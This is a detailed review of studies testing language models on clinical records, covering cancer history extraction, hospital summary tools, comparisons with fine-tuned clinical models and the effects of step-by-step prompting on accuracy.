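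Copied text causes a different problem in this invented case by making two dates misleading. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* quotes a *JAMA* viewpoint criticising the "lengthy cut-and-pasted content" of electronic records.

| Date | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Biopsy: cancer in the left breast; no sign of spread |
| May 2017 | Starts tamoxifen after surgery |
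| 10 June 2021 | Scan: new spot in the liver, "metastasis not excluded" |
| 2 July 2021 | Scanned report from another hospital: biopsy finds breast cancer in the liver |
| 20 July 2021 | Starts letrozole and palbociclib |
| November 2022 | Note: "switched to fulvestrant last month" |
| March 2023 | New note headed "metastatic breast cancer, diagnosed 2017", with the fulvestrant sentence copied in |

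The biopsy confirmed the recurrence on 2 July 2021, and the patient switched to fulvestrant in October 2022. Someone who read only the last note would conclude that the cancer had already spread in 2017 and that the patient switched in February 2023.

### The Stanford breast cancer study

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether language models could extract such histories without fine-tuning or labelled training data. They randomly selected 100 Stanford breast cancer patients who had received a commercial genomic test, a group with unusually complicated disease. The median patient had 6.5 years of follow-up, seven lines of therapy (successive drug treatments) and a chart of about 3,100 pages, or 2.3 million tokens.

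The pipeline has four steps:

1. Software exports the clinical notes, pathology reports, medication records and demographic data from Stanford's research database, without cleaning them.
2. It cuts each document into passages of about a paragraph.
3. For each question, it searches the types of document most likely to hold the answer. For the date of diagnosis, it tries pathology reports first and then clinical notes. Depending on the question, it uses exact words, a ranked keyword search, embeddings or a combination.
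4. A language model reads the selected passages with a prompt written for that question, and answers in a fixed format. Some questions take several passes, each building on the last.

GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received identical passages and prompts. Processing took 1 to 11 minutes per patient. For most questions, one of four breast cancer specialists set the reference standard by reading the chart.

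The researchers developed the prompts and search settings in a pilot phase and fixed them before the final evaluation. If the pilot used any of the 100 patients, the results are probably slightly too favourable. This is less of a concern because the team also ran the unchanged pipeline on 97 younger patients whose records experts had already reviewed. The experts had found 11 recurrences, and each of the two best models found 13. The expert was wrong about one disputed patient, and the model was wrong about another because the evidence was only in a different hospital's notes, which the database did not contain.

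### Recurrence, tumour features and genomic tests

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did best overall. The table gives the best model's agreement with the reference standard on each question.

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Did the cancer recur? | 99% |
| Date of distant recurrence, within 90 days | 96% |
| Hormone receptor status | 99% |
| HER2 status (a protein that some drugs target) | 96% |
| Clinical stage at diagnosis | 91% |
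| Inherited BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation | 100% |
| PIK3CA mutation in the tumour | 91% |
| ESR1 mutation in the tumour | 90% |

The 90-day margin is generous enough that, in the invented case, a model would count as correct whether it used the date of the scan, the biopsy or the first day of the new drugs. When Dickerson and colleagues narrowed the margin to 30 days, the two best models dated 82% and 90% of distant recurrences correctly.

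The models were less reliable at identifying where the cancer had returned. The two best models misclassified three and five recurrences in or near the breast as spread to distant organs. The error matters because doctors can often still try to cure a local recurrence.

Hormone receptor status was easier than stage because pathology reports usually state it directly, while stage requires combining findings from several documents. For PIK3CA and ESR1, the reference standard came from the testing company's files, but the models had only the text in Stanford's database. The database does not keep scanned documents or screenshots, which are often the only record of these test results.

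The study also treated "not found" as a negative result, so the model could miss many mutations and still reach 90% agreement. If 20 of the 100 patients had a mutation and all ten disagreements were misses, the model would have found only half of the mutations.

### Rebuilding the treatment history

A second oncologist independently listed each patient's cancer drugs and lines of therapy. Dickerson and colleagues compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. If one reader lists drugs A, B, C and D and another lists A, B, C and E, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Averaged over patients, the similarity to the first oncologist's lists was:

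| | Drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Two best models | 0.90 and 0.91 | 0.73 and 0.77 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The models found nearly as many of the right drugs as the second oncologist but were clearly worse at grouping them into lines. One wrong drug prevents an exact match for the whole line, but missing drugs alone probably don't explain the gap, because the oncologist's score fell by 0.09 between the two columns, while the models' scores fell by at least 0.13.

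All four models beat the coordinators, who had abstracted the records in 2022. The coordinators may have been less precise about drug names, so the researchers also tried treating similar drugs as one. This raised the coordinators' score for lines to 0.65, still below the worst model's 0.71. The coordinators did worse on larger charts, while most models did about equally well on charts of any size.

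The two best models agreed with each other on drugs (0.96) more closely than either agreed with the first oncologist. Both models received the same passages from the search, so neither could report a drug that the search missed. A hospital that accepted an answer because two models agreed would not catch such omissions.

### Would the errors change a study's conclusions?

Researchers often need accurate averages more than a perfect history for each patient. Dickerson and colleagues found a median overall survival of 78.2 months with the oncologists' data and with each model's. This agreement is weaker evidence of the models' accuracy than it seems, because fewer than half of the patients had a recorded date of death and the main analysis assumed that the others had died at their last visit. For those others, the models only had to get the date of diagnosis right, which they nearly always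 did.

Median recurrence-free survival is a better test because it also depends on when the cancer returned. It was 34.9 months in all three datasets.

The comparison by hormone receptor status was less stable. In the oncologists' data, patients whose tumours lacked the receptors had 1.86 times the risk of death (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.93). The models' data gave ratios of 1.66 and 1.60, with intervals that included 1 (no difference). The estimates are compatible, but a researcher with only a model's dataset would have reported that the difference was not statistically significant.

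### Short histories for radiologists

Radiologists need a much shorter cancer history before they interpret a scan. In June 2026, *Radiology* published a study by Karan Jani and colleagues at the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St. Louis. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* describes the method. Twenty radiologists chose ten items, including earlier treatment and sites of spread. Database queries selected the relevant records, and a model summarised them zero-shot. The researchers tested three OpenAI models on 50 patients, randomly selected from 2,433 with chest cancers.

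| Model | Accurate | Complete | Seconds per summary | Cost per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.9% | 95.5% | 221 | 3.0 cents |
| o3-mini | 97.3% | 66.7% | 404 | 15.4 cents |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.3% | 62.0% | 13 | 0.4 cents |

The older models seldom wrote anything false but left out about a third of the history. However, the completeness scores favour GPT-5-mini, because the researchers based the reference standard on its output. If all three models missed a fact, the standard might not contain it either. The researchers also judged accuracy against the text the queries selected, so the scores do not account for anything the queries missed.

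GPT-5-mini was barely faster than the 240-second benchmark set by timing two radiology residents, but it could still save time by preparing summaries in advance. The researchers projected extra revenue of $19,525 to $70,942 a year per radiologist, assuming each reads only cancer scans. An accompanying editorial called for studies that measure the time saved after radiologists have checked the summaries.

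### RadOnc-GPT: an agent that queries the databases

RadOnc-GPT, developed at the Mayo Clinic, is an agent, a model that can call software functions and choose its next step. Its functions fetch whole categories of records, such as a patient's urology notes since a given date, rather than searching for similar passages. The model used in this test was GPT-4o.

The prompts limit the agent's choice of which records to fetch. To look for a recurrence, GPT-4o must fetch the treatment details, the radiation oncology and pathology notes and the radiology reports. It fetches urology notes only if the diagnosis calls for them. The agent took 10 to 20 seconds per patient.

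Holmes and colleagues first checked that the agent could copy facts from the database. It matched every demographic field for 500 patients and the radiotherapy details for 497 of them. They then tested it on three harder questions. For each question, one oncologist reviewed every case where the agent's answer differed from the existing label.

| | Patients | Agreement with original labels | Label wrong | Agent wrong | Undecided |
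|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jawbone death after radiotherapy | 233 | 84.5% | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| Prostate cancer recurrence | 80 | 92.5% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Head and neck cancer recurrence | 82 | 92.7% | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The oncologists judged the agent right and the label wrong in 30 of the 48 disputes. Most of these label errors concerned jawbone death, often because the earlier information was outdated or wrong. For recurrence alone, the oncologists attributed six errors to the agent and five to the labels.

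RadOnc-GPT is useful for auditing a registry, because oncologists found 30 wrong labels by reviewing only the 48 of 395 cases where the agent disagreed with the label. Its accuracy is less clear. Holmes and colleagues report that it rose from 87.8% to 95.4% after the review. Their results table lists 18 remaining errors, but the oncologists attributed only 13 to the agent, which would give 96.7%. Nobody reviewed the 347 cases where the agent agreed with the label, so 95.4% and 96.7% are both probably too favourable, like the corrected results for catheter infections at Barnes-Jewish Hospital.

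### A hospital tool that read 6% of the notes

The breast cancer and RadOnc-GPT teams built their systems to find particular facts in old records, but a tool built into a hospital's record system may have a different purpose. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint on Epic's IP Insights, a tool used at seven hospitals in one health system. The evaluation covered 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters, and the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes.

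The researchers also built an automated detector that split each summary into statements and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. Yesil Science calls these statements fabricated, which is accurate only if the detector is right. The researchers validated it on only five summaries, where it disagreed with doctors on about 9 of 295 statements. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held across all the summaries, about a quarter of the flagged statements would be correct.

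The tool was also inconsistent. When it generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found it easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

Another hospital pilot found far less invented content. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that doctors reviewing 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro found hallucinations in 2 and omissions in 25. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that doctors kept some of the model's draft in 57% of 384 discharges and that missing details remained the main concern. The pilot's error counts are not directly comparable with the IP Insights figure, which counts individual statements flagged by software rather than whole summaries in which a doctor noticed an error.

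Neither evaluation tested cancer histories. In *AI for Clinicians*, Epic describes its inpatient tool as analysing recent data and highlighting important updates, so it may skip most old notes by design. That could suit a doctor who wants to know what changed overnight. But in the invented case, a tool that read only recent notes would probably repeat the wrong date from the copied heading.

### What a longer context window would fix

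A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A longer window reduces the need to select passages, but it helps with only some of the errors in these studies.

| Failure | Example from the invented case | Effect of a longer window |
|---|---|---|
| The model never receives the evidence | The liver biopsy exists only as a scanned image | Helps if the database has the text but the search missed it; no help here |
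| The model misreads the evidence | It takes "diagnosed 2017" as the date the cancer spread | May help by including the original biopsy, but also adds more misleading text |
| The model puts events in the wrong order | It dates the switch to fulvestrant from the copied note | Lets the model see both notes, but it still has to recognise the copy |

Holmes and colleagues limited each RadOnc-GPT conversation to 95,000 tokens. In the rare cases that exceeded this limit, the software cut the oldest records first. This could remove the original diagnosis, which a model needs to distinguish a recurrence from a new cancer. A larger limit would keep that diagnosis in the conversation.

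For the Stanford patients, even a window of one million tokens would hold less than half of the median chart. Reading everything would also be expensive. At the GPT-4o price Holmes and colleagues give, $2.50 per million tokens, one pass through 2.3 million tokens would cost about $5.75, and asking 13 questions separately would cost about $75 per patient. Asking them together would cost less, but would be useful only if the model could still answer each one well.

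Giving a model more text can also make it misread more often. In the catheter study, GPT-4o raised about twice as many false alarms with whole notes as with selected excerpts. The Stanford models also made errors of interpretation when they classified local breast cancer recurrences as distant, since they had already found evidence that the cancer was back.

Lines of therapy seem to be hard mostly because of order and grouping. The models found most of the drugs, but they also had to decide which ones the patient took together and when the patient moved from one treatment to the next. Ordinary code could do part of this work by sorting dated events and applying a fixed definition of a line. The model would still have to supply the right dates, including the October 2022 switch that a note from March 2023 describes as "last month".

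To find out which failure caused a particular error, researchers could give the model the passages the oncologist relied on. If the model then answered correctly, the error came from the search or the database. If it still got the answer wrong, a longer context window would be unlikely to help.

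## Comparisons with models trained on labelled records

The cancer studies compared general models with people. A hospital may also want to know whether a general model does as well as one trained for the task on labelled records. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that it usually did not. Specialised clinical models with 345 million parameters clearly beat larger general models given a few examples in the prompt, even when there were few labelled records for fine-tuning. Later comparisons have produced conflicting results, partly because they address two different kinds of question.

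### Applying a criterion and predicting an outcome

Suppose a 74-year-old man is about to go home after treatment for heart failure. His notes mention breathlessness when climbing one flight of stairs, a weak heart on ultrasound, two earlier admissions this year and nobody at home to help. A trial coordinator wants to know whether he has symptomatic heart failure, and a bed manager wants to know whether he will be readmitted within 30 days.

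The notes contain the answer to the coordinator's question. A model that can interpret medical language and is given the definition can find the breathlessness and the ultrasound result without any information about the hospital's other patients.

The bed manager's question requires a prediction. A general model will have learned from its training text that earlier admissions and living alone raise the risk of readmission, but not how much each factor matters. That may depend on whether nurses visit after discharge, or how readily the emergency department admits people. A model trained on thousands of past discharges can estimate how much each factor matters from what happened to those patients. It can still only give a probability, because two patients with identical notes may fare differently.

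Most prediction studies report AUROC, which depends only on how well a model ranks patients. A general model that ranks them correctly therefore scores just as well without data on what share of a hospital's patients return.

Labelling whether a chart meets a criterion also takes more work than labelling whether a patient returned to the hospital, because an expert has to read the chart. The hospital's database already records who returned, so a prediction model can have hundreds of thousands of labels without anyone reading a chart.

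### Five tasks at NYU Langone

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, trained a family of models called Lang1 from scratch on 80 billion tokens of hospital text from NYU Langone Health in New York and 627 billion tokens of web text. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled notes. Four of their five tasks were to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of stay and refusal of an insurance claim. The fifth was to estimate the Charlson index, the measure of other illnesses that also goes into the LACE score. All the test notes came from 2024, after the training data ended.

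| Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned on the tasks? | Average AUROC | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7% to 95.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | Yes | 80.5% | 70.4% to 91.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | No | 72.5% | 60.4% to 94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4% to 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not public | No | 59.5% | 49.4% to 69.8% |

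After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2, a small general model the same size as Lang1-1B, matched zero-shot DeepSeek R1 but did not outperform it. Lang1-1B's advantage came from combining fine-tuning on labelled records with earlier training on hospital notes.

GPT-4o's score is probably too low. The researchers could not obtain probabilities from it, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers. This method can hardly distinguish a 2% risk of death from an 8% risk, because the model would probably answer "no" all ten times in both cases. Fewer than 2% of the patients died in hospital, so most of the relevant differences were between low risks like these.

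DeepSeek R1 predicted deaths with an AUROC of 94.2%, only 1.7 points below Lang1-1B, but on the other four tasks it averaged about 67%, compared with about 83% for Lang1-1B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the warning signs of death in these notes closely resemble those in published case reports, which are included in general models' training data. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since septic shock is dangerous in any hospital, while an insurer's reasons for refusing a claim rarely appear in medical literature.

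DeepSeek R1 did poorly on the Charlson task, which involves applying a known score, but this is weak evidence about whether it can apply the score to facts it has been given. The researchers calculated the correct answers from diagnosis codes and gave the models only an admission note, so a model had to predict which illnesses the hospital had coded. The result is therefore not a clear exception to the distinction between criteria and outcomes.

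Before fine-tuning, Lang1 performed at about chance level on the five tasks, although it had already been trained on millions of notes from the New York hospital. Familiarity with local language was therefore not enough, and the model needed training on notes paired with outcomes. Much of what it learned from fine-tuning also applied at another hospital. On readmissions at a Boston hospital, Lang1-1B did only 1.2 points better after fine-tuning on Boston's records than after fine-tuning on New York's. General models seem to lack training on outcomes more than knowledge of a particular hospital.

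### Predictions from tables

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 general and medical language models with older methods on public hospital data. The team ran the language models in April and September 2025. One test used measurements such as vital signs from the same Boston hospital. The table shows AUROC. Some figures for conventional models come from the study's preprint, *ClinicRealm* (2024), which the team later updated.

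| Model | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on all 8,750 training patients | 94.3% | 82.5% |
| Best model trained on ten patients | 80.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5, no training | 81.3% | 65.7% |

GPT-5 was far behind the fully trained models and close to those trained on ten patients. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode did about as well as GPT-5 or slightly better. The test set had only 200 patients, 17 of whom died, so a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

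Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4o scored 86.0% on deaths, well above the best model trained on ten patients. They call this result zero-shot, although the prompt included example cases. Without those examples, GPT-4o scored 76.2%, below that model.

General knowledge can fail badly at predicting length of stay. In the preprint, models predicted how many more days COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China would stay. GPT-4o was wrong by 14.6 days on average, compared with 2.1 days for the best fully trained model and 3.2 for the best model trained on ten patients. The average stay was about a week, so GPT-4o must have greatly overestimated many stays. A few local cases would have shown how quickly these patients left the hospital or died.

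### Predictions from notes

Zero-shot models did much better on notes. Zhu and colleagues compared them with GatorTron, a smaller model pretrained on clinical notes, which they fine-tuned for each question.

| Notes and question | Best zero-shot model | GPT-5 | Fine-tuned GatorTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours: death in hospital | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| Discharge summary: death in hospital | 97.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 97.6% | 91.5% |
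| Discharge summary: readmission | 87.6% (o3-mini) | 86.3% | 76.0% |

The researchers describe the task in the second row as classifying documents. The doctor who wrote the discharge summary already knew whether the patient had died, and although the researchers deleted words such as "deceased", other parts of the text could still reveal the outcome. The task in the first row is a real prediction, but the zero-shot models lead by only two or three points on a test set with 20 deaths.

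The fine-tuned models also received less of each patient's notes, at most 512 tokens (roughly 380 words) compared with up to 8,192 tokens for the zero-shot models. GatorTron may therefore not have received the passages containing the answer, and part of the zero-shot models' lead may come from receiving more text.

The readmission scores are surprisingly high, given that no zero-shot model at NYU exceeded about 71% on that task. One reason may be that Zhu and colleagues counted deaths within 30 days of discharge as readmissions. Such a case would be easy to identify if the summary recorded that the patient was going home to die. The NYU team, by contrast, excluded palliative care notes.

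The choice of model may also matter. In the ClinicRealm preprint, DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.2% at predicting readmission from discharge summaries, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.3% on the same patients. DeepSeek-R1 was the best zero-shot model at NYU, so a different general model might have narrowed the gap there.

Five clinicians also rated the best model's explanations of its predictions. Explanations for predictions of readmission from discharge summaries averaged 2.8 out of 5 for clinical accuracy and safety, compared with 4.3 for predictions of death. A model can evidently rank patients well even when doctors find its reasons unconvincing.

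Adding the tables to the notes lowered GPT-5's AUROC from 97.6% to 92.0% for deaths and from 86.3% to 73.8% for readmissions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra measurements diluted the stronger evidence in the notes.

### Psychiatric symptoms in Spanish notes

Training can also help greatly when the answer is already in the text. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* tested 11 open models on notes from a psychiatric hospital in Manizales, Colombia. The models had to identify which of 109 concepts, such as guilt, delusions or poor insight, appeared in each of 358 notes. The fine-tuning used 1,477 other notes that two clinicians had labelled. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the models.

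| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-small (24 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Aya-35B | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Aya-8B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |

Without fine-tuning, most of the models answered "yes" too often. Aya-8B found 89% of the true mentions, but only 13% of its positive answers were correct. Even the best zero-shot model did far worse than an older program that searched for set phrases, which scored 0.85 on the 88 concepts it covered. The researchers had built that program from the same labelled notes, so it also relied on the annotators' labels. After fine-tuning, several models matched or slightly outperformed it.

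### Local vocabulary, annotation rules or missing definitions?

The researchers also tested the fine-tuned models on notes from a psychiatric hospital in another part of Colombia, where fine-tuning would have helped little if the models had mainly lacked the Manizales hospital's own jargon. Most of the benefit carried over. Mistral-small's macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.81 and Aya-35B's from 0.86 to 0.83, although one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. But both hospitals use Colombian psychiatric Spanish, and the same clinicians labelled both sets of notes, so this test can't distinguish the effect of learning regional vocabulary from that of learning the annotators' habits.

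Other results suggest that fine-tuning taught the model the annotators' habits. Some of the largest gains were for "hypothymia" (low mood) and "altered prospection" (a disturbed view of the future). Most of the concepts that gained this much appeared in few training notes, and the test notes nearly always used wording close to the concept's name. A model doesn't need hundreds of examples to recognise such wording, so it probably had to learn not to count every other description of sadness or hopelessness.

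An experiment with invented notes supports this. To make a model they could share without exposing patient data, the researchers had Llama3-70B write sentences containing particular symptoms and fine-tuned Mistral-small on them. At first they labelled only the symptom each sentence was meant to contain, although many sentences also mentioned others. The resulting model scored 0.49, worse than Mistral-small without fine-tuning. Using the phrase-search program to label the other symptoms in the same text raised the score to 0.79.

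Missing definitions probably explain part of the gap too. The zero-shot prompt gave no examples or other information about what the annotators counted. Including up to five phrases the annotators had accepted raised Mistral-small's score by 0.14, more than half of the gain from fine-tuning. A written definition might have helped as much or more. When Wornow and colleagues rewrote the trial criteria to match the experts' labels, GPT-4 overtook the best rule-based system without any change to its weights.

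### Substance use: the same model before and after training

Fine-tuning made less difference in English when the general model was large. In *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues (2025) searched sentences from Boston hospital notes for eight categories, including heroin, cocaine, injection drug use and misuse of prescription opioids. They fine-tuned two sizes of the same general model on 804 labelled sentences and tested them on 6,443 others.

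| Model | Training or examples | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | None | 0.871 |
| The same model | Fine-tuned | 0.917 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 0.362 |
| The same model | Five examples in the prompt | 0.716 |
| The same model | Fine-tuned, with three examples in the prompt | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.885 |
| ClinicalBERT, a small clinical model | Fine-tuned | 0.308 |

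Fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by less than 0.05. It raised the small model's score much more, bringing it close to the large model's. A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers therefore has more reason to fine-tune. ClinicalBERT, an older kind of specialised model, did poorly with so few labels, even though it was pretrained on clinical notes.

The large model gained most on misuse of prescription opioids, where its F1 rose from 0.729 to 0.815. GPT-4o scored only 0.690 on this category but at least 0.96 on all the others. Unlike a mention of heroin, which is usually enough to decide the label, a mention of oxycodone may describe ordinary treatment, so the correct label depends on what the annotators accepted as evidence of misuse.

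Fine-tuning did not remove this problem. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 433 errors by the fine-tuned 70B model. In 126 of them it inferred heroin use from a mention of injecting drugs, and in 103 it assumed without evidence that opioid use was illicit. The inference about heroin might often be right, but the annotation rules did not allow it. GPT-5.1 made the same kind of mistake with the hospital infection definitions.

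These scores would not apply directly to whole records. About half of the test sentences mentioned drug use, compared with 1.4% of all sentences in the notes, so false alarms would be much more common in practice.

### Naming a disease and recalling its code

A model may interpret a record correctly and still fail because it hasn't learned an arbitrary convention. Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, gave five chatbots parts of 300 patients' discharge summaries. They asked for the main diagnosis, its codes in ICD-9 (an older version of the standard list) and the risk of readmission.

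| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct ICD-9 code | Correct readmission category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 90.0% | 45.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 40.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 84.7% | 40.7% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 79.0% | 14.7% | 40.7% |

All five models named the disease far more often than they gave the right code. The diagnosis scores may be too high, because an answer counted as correct if its embedding was similar enough to that of the recorded diagnosis. Even so, much of the gap probably arises because the models had to recall code numbers. Software could look up the code once the model had named the disease, which would require no fine-tuning.

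The readmission question had a different problem, because the models could not know the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk. The researchers had calculated these from their own sample, based on each patient's total number of admissions in the database. Half of the patients had only one admission, so answering "low" every time would have been 50% accurate, and the three older models did worse than that. The two reasoning models had much higher accuracy, but their macro-F1 scores (0.42 and 0.41) were almost the same as Llama 3.1's (0.41).

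Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues conclude that the models need task-specific fine-tuning. However, they did not test a fine-tuned model and gave each chatbot each prompt only once, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning would help more than a code list and clear risk categories.

### Adding a medical knowledge graph

KERAP tries to improve zero-shot prediction by supplying medical knowledge instead of labels. Xie, Cui and colleagues, in *KERAP*, used a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as links between two things, such as a drug and a disease. Their graph has about 2.4 million entries and 48 million links. The system has to predict whether a patient will have a given diagnosis at the next visit, using coded data from the current one. GPT-4o-mini does the work in three steps:

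1. It matches the disease to the closest entry in the graph.
2. It retrieves the links for that entry and summarises them as evidence for the disease or as factors unrelated to it.
3. It makes a first prediction from the patient's record and the supporting evidence, then checks it against the list of unrelated factors.

The next table shows accuracy. The last column is calculated from the share of patients who had the diagnosis.

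| Diagnosis at the next visit | Patients with it | Asking GPT-4o-mini directly | KERAP | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment after a stroke | 22.3% | 21.3% | 72.4% | 77.7% |
| Pneumonia | 21.7% | 33.8% | 74.2% | 78.3% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 25.5% | 33.5% | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Heart failure | 39.2% | 46.2% | 70.8% | 60.8% |

When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini predicted the disease for most patients, and for nearly all of the stroke patients. KERAP corrected much of this bias, but its average accuracy of 73.4% is hardly better than the 72.8% from always answering "no". Its weighted F1 scores are clearly higher than those from always answering "no" for kidney disease and heart failure, but only slightly higher for the other two diseases.

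It is also unclear how much the medical facts helped. Average accuracy was 33.7% with a direct question, 48.2% with the graph alone, 54.9% with a second check alone and 73.4% with both. But in one published example, the list of factors supposedly unrelated to chronic kidney disease includes hypertension, one of its main causes. The list may have worked partly by making the model less likely to answer "yes". A reminder that a code is not proof of a disease had a similar effect on GPT-4 in the KEEPER experiments.

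After training on 500 to 1,000 patients, two standard statistical methods, logistic regression and random forests, were about two points more accurate than KERAP. Xie and colleagues argue that KERAP avoids the cost of expert labels. This advantage matters less for this task because the label is a diagnosis at the next visit, which the hospital's database already contains for past patients.

### How fair were the comparisons?

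| Comparison | Model size | Work on the zero-shot prompt | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 and DeepSeek R1 | Favoured the zero-shot model | One multiple-choice format | Charlson labels came from codes the model could not see |
| ClinicRealm, tables | Favoured the zero-shot models | Three versions, with units and normal ranges | Little room for dispute about deaths |
| ClinicRealm, notes | Favoured the zero-shot models, which also saw more text | Prompts asked for reasoning | Deaths after discharge counted as readmissions |
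| Psychiatric concepts | Equal | A basic question about each concept | None in the prompt |
| Substance use | Equal | Several rounds of revision | Annotators followed a written guide |
| KERAP and statistical methods | Favoured the zero-shot model | Two stages with retrieved facts | Some of the facts were doubtful |

The substance-use study is the best test of what fine-tuning adds, because it compares the same model before and after training and the researchers had worked on the prompt. The psychiatric study also uses the same models throughout, but part of its much larger gap may come from the missing definitions. Neither study tests outcome prediction, so the small gain from fine-tuning the large model in the substance-use study doesn't suggest that a hospital could predict readmissions without training data. Lang1's lead is weak evidence that trial criteria require fine-tuning, since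 GPT-4 came close to a fine-tuned model on those without being fine-tuned itself.

The newest general models in any of these comparisons are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zhu and colleagues tested in September 2025. The psychiatric study appeared in October 2026, but its newest model dates from January 2025. Models from late 2026 would probably do better on the psychiatric and substance-use notes, especially if the prompt included the annotators' guide. Reading the notes better would help less in predicting readmissions or insurance refusals, because the notes often don't contain the information that decides them.

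## How prompt, model, language and input change accuracy

The comparisons with trained models often changed several things at once, such as the model, its size, the prompt and the amount of text. Other experiments changed one of these and kept most of the others fixed, which makes it easier to see what a hospital gains or loses from each choice.

### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction to reason step by step before answering. For example, a model asked whether a patient has had two admissions this year might first list each admission with its date. The technique often helps with mathematics and coding.

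Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested whether it also helps with clinical text. They gave 95 models 87 tasks in nine languages, based on patient records, case reports and online consultations. Each model did every task with a direct prompt, which asked only for the answer, and again with the step-by-step instruction added. With the instruction, 82 of the 95 models did worse. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3, while some other models lost more than 8 points. The 13 models that improved gained 2.2 points at most. (The score combines accuracy, F1 and word overlap with a reference text, so 44 does not mean that 44% of answers were right.)

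To look for causes, the researchers examined the written reasoning of several models. The loss was larger when the reasoning was longer, and smaller when it kept to the medical concepts in the record. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations. An expert review also found cases where a model treated an old condition as current. These are correlations, so they don't prove that long reasoning causes errors. Formatting may also explain part of the loss, because some models apparently failed to give a valid answer in many step-by-step replies.

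*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting made the medical model MedGemma less accurate on a set of 4,183 exam questions. The prompting corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 right answers wrong. On a question about pesticide poisoning, the model identified atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose a drug that would make the poisoning worse.

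### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained to work through a problem before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. The step-by-step instruction lowered their scores too. Wu and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode can be switched on or off, and their results suggest that the trained reasoning itself does help.

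| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Reasoning off, direct prompt | Reasoning off, step-by-step prompt | Reasoning on, direct prompt | Reasoning on, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| 14 billion | 36.8 | 34.6 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| 32 billion | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| 235 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

At every size, results were best with reasoning on and the instruction left out. OHDSI likewise found that KEEPER's prompts for newer models no longer need such an instruction.

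Other tests found smaller benefits from trained reasoning. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 301 clinician-written questions about Stanford records. The model answered 24.6% correctly with reasoning off and 26.6% with it on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An instruction to follow four explicit steps lowered accuracy to 19.3%, but cut the share of answers with invented facts from 9.6% to 0.3%. Accuracy fell as questions required more steps, from 30.6% for a single fact to 17.6% for combining several sources.

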